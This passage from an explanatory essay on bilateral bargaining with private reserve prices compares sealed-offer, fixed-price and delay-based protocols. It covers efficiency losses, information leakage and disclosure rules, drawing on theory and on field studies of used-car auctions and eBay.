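Whether traders decide to take part before or after learning their own limits matters a great deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who found honest rules that complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy but leave some participants expecting a loss. A symmetric rule of this kind would give each side in the example an average gain of 1/12. But it would charge buyers even when they don't trade, and any buyer with a maximum below 0.41 would expect to lose. Such a buyer would agree to take part only before learning its maximum.

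Two firms whose reserve prices change at random from month to month could therefore sign such a contract before they know next year's reserve prices, but firms with persistent reserve prices already know them. If two such firms discount the future equally, a year of monthly sales is in effect one sale in twelve parts, and the theorem applies to the whole year.

The result also depends on reserve prices being able to take any value in their ranges. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's minimum is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's maximum is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's minimum is 1 and the buyer's maximum is 3, and a fixed price of 2 always achieves it. The impossibility returns if there is even a small chance of values in between.

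Ausubel and colleagues cite work showing that efficient trade may be possible when the two reserve prices are correlated, as they might be if both followed the price of steel. Garratt and Pycia find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that it is also possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk. Having more traders also reduces the loss, though this doesn't help a buyer and a seller who depend on each other. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers and a price that balances supply and demand, the loss shrinks with the square of the number on each side, so doubling both numbers cuts it to about a quarter.

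### Sealed offers or a fixed price

Some loss is unavoidable in the example, so the practical question is how small a protocol can make it. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a rule under which each side submits one sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers.

Each side shades its offer. In the best-known equilibrium, a seller with a minimum of s asks 2s/3 + 1/4, so asks are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.92. A buyer with a maximum of b that bids x, within that range, then gains on average

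3/2 × (x − 1/4) × (b − 3x/4 − 1/16)

The first two factors give the chance of a trade, and the last gives the average gain when one happens. The expression is highest at x = 2b/3 + 1/12. A buyer with a maximum of 0.7 therefore bids 0.55 and gains 0.101 on average, compared with 0.076 from bidding the true maximum.

When both sides shade their offers, they trade only if the buyer's maximum exceeds the seller's minimum by at least 1/4. The average total gain is 9/64, or 84 per cent of the 1/6 they would gain if every worthwhile trade went through. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised protocol achieves a higher average gain in this example. Almost 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

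In a simpler protocol, a neutral party sets a fixed price p before either side speaks, and the two trade if both accept it. Neither side can influence the price, so each does best to answer honestly whatever the other does. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) gives a general formula for the average gain, which in the example becomes p(1 − p)/2. At a price of 1/2, the average gain is 1/8, which is 75 per cent of the full gain and eight ninths of the best achievable.

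The two protocols prevent different trades. Sealed offers always lead to a trade when the buyer's maximum exceeds the seller's minimum by more than 1/4. A fixed price of 1/2 does not, because it prevents a trade between a seller with a minimum of 0.05 and a buyer with a maximum of 0.45. If these limits stay the same across sessions, the pair loses a gain of 0.4 in every session. However, the fixed price allows a trade between a seller with a minimum of 0.45 and a buyer with a maximum of 0.55, which sealed offers would prevent.

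Sealed offers and fixed prices also reveal very different amounts of information. In the sealed-offer equilibrium, each offer rises with the trader's reserve price, so anyone who knows the formula can calculate the reserve price from the offer. For example, an ask of 0.45 means the seller's minimum is 0.3. This works for every seller with a minimum up to 0.75 and every buyer with a maximum of at least 0.25, the ranges in which a trade is possible. With a fixed price, each side only answers yes or no, and each answer carries one bit of information when the price is 1/2.

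The table shows how much bargaining reveals about one side's reserve price, measured by the average error of the other side's best guess. This error is 0.25 before any bargaining.

| Protocol | Average total gain | Share of the full gain | Worthwhile trades completed | Average error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reserve prices public | 0.167 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Sealed offers, both shown afterwards | 0.141 | 84% | 56% | 0.016 at most |
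| Sealed offers, only the result shown | 0.141 | 84% | 56% | 0.145 |
| Fixed price of 1/2, both answers shown | 0.125 | 75% | 50% | 0.125 |
| Fixed price of 1/2, only the result shown | 0.125 | 75% | 50% | 0.188 |

A mediator that keeps failed offers secret makes sealed offers much more private on average, but this protection disappears after a deal. Each side can then work out the other's offer from the midpoint price, and the other's reserve price from that offer. After a deal at the fixed price, the average error in estimating the other side's reserve price is still 0.125. For parties that will trade again, this difference in privacy after a deal probably matters more than the average over all sessions.

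It also casts doubt on the 84 per cent, since the equilibrium is for a single session. In repeated dealings, the ratchet effect would give both sides a further reason to shade their offers, and more trades would fail. A permanently fixed price does not create this incentive, so its 75 per cent should still hold in repeated dealings.

A badly chosen fixed price can lose much of the gain from trade. In the example, a price of 0.8 secures only 48 per cent of the full gain. McAfee proves that if the buyer's median reserve price is above the seller's, any fixed price between the two medians secures at least half of the full gain. The party choosing the price therefore needs only a rough idea of the market and no information about the individuals. McAfee also finds, using exponential distributions, that the share lost tends to be largest when the total gain is small.

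More of the gains from trade are lost when a broker sets the rules to maximize its own profit. In the example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that such a broker allows a trade only if the buyer's maximum exceeds the seller's minimum by at least 1/2. The average total gain is then 1/12, half of the full amount, and the broker keeps half of that. The payments also reveal both reserve prices, because the buyer pays the seller's minimum plus 1/2 and the seller receives the buyer's maximum minus 1/2.

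People seem to handle sealed offers fairly well. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which participants captured a large part of the available gains and behaved roughly as the linear formulas predict. But the rule also has many other equilibria, and some are much less efficient. In one of them, each side offers exactly 1/2 if it would trade at that price and otherwise makes an offer that can't succeed. Sealed offers then produce the same trades as the fixed price and reveal the same information about reserve prices.

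### Waiting as evidence

The sealed-offer rule requires great discipline from both sides. According to Ausubel and colleagues, there is a 7 in 32 chance that the offers reveal a zone of agreement less than 1/4 wide. Both sides then know that a deal would benefit them, but they must still walk away. If they expected a second chance, they would make different offers the first time.

Bargainers who can keep talking can also wait to show how little they stand to gain. Suppose a seller asks 0.35 now but would accept 0.20 from a buyer who waits until the deal has lost half its value. A buyer with a maximum of 0.9 gains 0.55 by accepting now and only 0.35 by waiting. A buyer with a maximum of 0.4 gains 0.05 now and 0.10 by waiting. Only the second buyer waits, so the delay is credible evidence that the buyer's maximum is low.

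Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, let bargainers choose when to reply and found equilibria in which they signal their strength by how long they wait. The delay persists even when the protocol allows very quick replies. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, extended the idea to cases where both sides have a private reserve price. Neither side makes an offer at first. The side that expects to gain more makes the first offer, and the timing of that offer reveals its reserve price. The other side either accepts at once or reveals its own reserve price by waiting again, then makes a counteroffer that splits the remaining gain equally.

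Suppose a seller has a minimum of 0.1, a buyer has a maximum of 0.4, and a deal loses about 1 per cent of its value each day. By Cramton's formulas for the 0-to-1 example, the seller asks 0.40 on day 30. The buyer stays silent for another 69 days and then bids 0.25, which the seller accepts when 37 per cent of the deal's original value is left. With sealed offers, the two would have traded on the first day at 0.33.

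Every worthwhile trade eventually happens in this equilibrium, but delay reduces the average total gain to 6/64, or 56 per cent of the full amount. The equilibrium also reveals nearly as much as published offers do. If each side can see when the other makes an offer or gives up, the average error falls to about 0.04. Cramton stresses that this is only one of many possible equilibria, and cites other work in which bargaining over time achieves as much as the sealed-offer rule.

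Sellers with a minimum above 0.57 and buyers with a maximum below 0.43 nonetheless do better in Cramton's game, where they can delay, than with sealed offers. They gain little from a trade and so lose little by waiting, while the sealed-offer rule prevents many of them from trading at all. A protocol that imposes a short deadline or fixed reply times, perhaps to keep response times from leaking information, takes away their only credible way to show that they can't offer better terms.

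Removing that signal can also hurt the side that would have received it. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren analyses a seller that can break off talks and sell on the open market. This option limits how long a buyer with a low maximum can hold out to show that its maximum is low. Buyers with high maximums then no longer always accept the seller's offer immediately, and the option can leave the seller worse off.

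### Unrealised gains in real markets

These losses are hard to measure in real negotiations because researchers rarely observe reserve prices. When a negotiation fails, there may have been no price that both sides would have accepted.

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2021) studies wholesale used-car auctions in which a buyer and seller may bargain by alternating offers after the bidding ends. Larsen uses about 265,000 of these exchanges to estimate both sides' values, then compares the actual outcomes with the best that theory allows. In a 2014 version of the study, he finds that 17 to 24 per cent of pairs fail to trade although both could have gained, and that these failures lose 12 to 23 per cent of the available gains.

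The sealed-offer example falls inside both ranges, with 22 per cent of all pairs missing a worthwhile trade and 16 per cent of the gains lost. The match means little, though, because used-car values aren't spread evenly as they are in the example. Larsen concludes that the losses aren't due only to the constraint that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. A different protocol or different bargaining behaviour could therefore, in principle, recover some of the lost gains without anyone disclosing a reserve price.

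The eBay data are broader but less direct. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* covers 88 million listings on the Best Offer platform, more than 25 million of which led to bargaining. One third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as theory predicts when both sides know each other's reserve prices. Most of the others ended in delay or no deal, which fits models with private reserve prices. These counts don't show how many of the failed negotiations had a price that both sides would have accepted.

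Freyberger and Larsen address that problem with the bounds described earlier. For the median product in their sample, 37 per cent of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the item more than the seller. For the popular phone mentioned earlier, their preferred assumptions imply that at least 46 per cent of the possible deals fell through. Secrecy does not explain all of these failures, since an eBay buyer may lose interest or find the same item elsewhere.

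Delay on eBay also behaves roughly as a signal should. In *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, Fong and Waisman (2025) use the same data to estimate what happens when one side replies more slowly. Because slow repliers may differ from fast ones in other ways, they use each person's delay in an earlier negotiation, over another item with another opponent, to isolate differences in speed unrelated to the current deal.

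Sellers take 5.4 hours on average to make a counteroffer. Doubling that delay lowers the chance of a sale by 4.4 per cent, or 1.3 percentage points, and makes buyers more likely to decline than to make another offer. When buyers are slower, sellers make fewer counteroffers but accept more often, and the chance of a sale doesn't measurably change. As Cramton's model predicts, sellers whose prices are high compared with similar goods tend to reply more slowly, and so do buyers who make low offers. But Fong and Waisman can't tell whether anyone delays on purpose, or whether the other side takes slowness as a sign of a tough reserve price or of patience.

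Studies of language models call for similar caution. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* presents the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents leave some gains unrealised, but the theorem applies to bargainers who play their best strategies against each other. Agents that are more candid than serves their interest can complete more trades than the theorem allows, and agents that bargain badly can lose trades for other reasons.

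### Choosing what to reveal

Concealment doesn't always benefit the party that conceals. Gayer and Segev (2012), in *Revealing private information in bargaining*, study a seller that makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer after the buyer has had a chance to pass on information. The buyer chooses what kind of information to pass on before it knows its exact maximum. In effect, buyers with low maximums reveal them and buyers with high ones conceal them. Both sides gain on average, and more worthwhile trades take place.

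Disclosing a range for the buyer's maximum can prevent lost sales. Suppose the maximum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the seller's minimum is 0. Without any disclosure, the seller asks 1/2 and loses half of its possible sales. If the buyer's software instead announces whether the maximum is between 1/2 and 1, between 1/4 and 1/2, between 1/8 and 1/4 and so on, the seller's most profitable price is the bottom of the announced range, so every buyer accepts.

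| | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Share of worthwhile trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.25 | 0.125 | 50% |
| Buyer's band disclosed | 0.333 | 0.167 | 100% |

The announcement leaks two bits on average, yet no buyer pays more than before. Buyers with low maximums reveal the most because their bands are the narrowest. But a buyer with a high maximum would still like to appear to have a lower one, so the buyer must commit to the rule before it knows its maximum, for example by using software it can't override. If the reserve price persists across sessions, the seller can also use the announced band in later ones, so the table's figures hold only for a single sale.

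A seller that deals with several buyers also has to decide whether each may see the others' offers. Lee (2022), in *Confidentiality and Competition in Concurrent Bargaining*, analyses buyers who compete to trade with a seller that has private information. If past offers are public, every rival learns from the seller's response to a buyer's bid without sharing the risk of making it. If offers are confidential, only the bidder learns from the response, so it may risk an early loss on an experimental offer because it expects to profit later from knowing more than its competitors.

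The seller may benefit from those experiments and may want to limit how many buyers can take part. Lee suggests this could help explain why companies selling large assets often admit only pre-qualified bidders. Confidentiality of this kind hides a buyer's offers from its rivals, but the buyer still sees the seller's response. The seller gains because buyers have a reason to pay for information about the seller.
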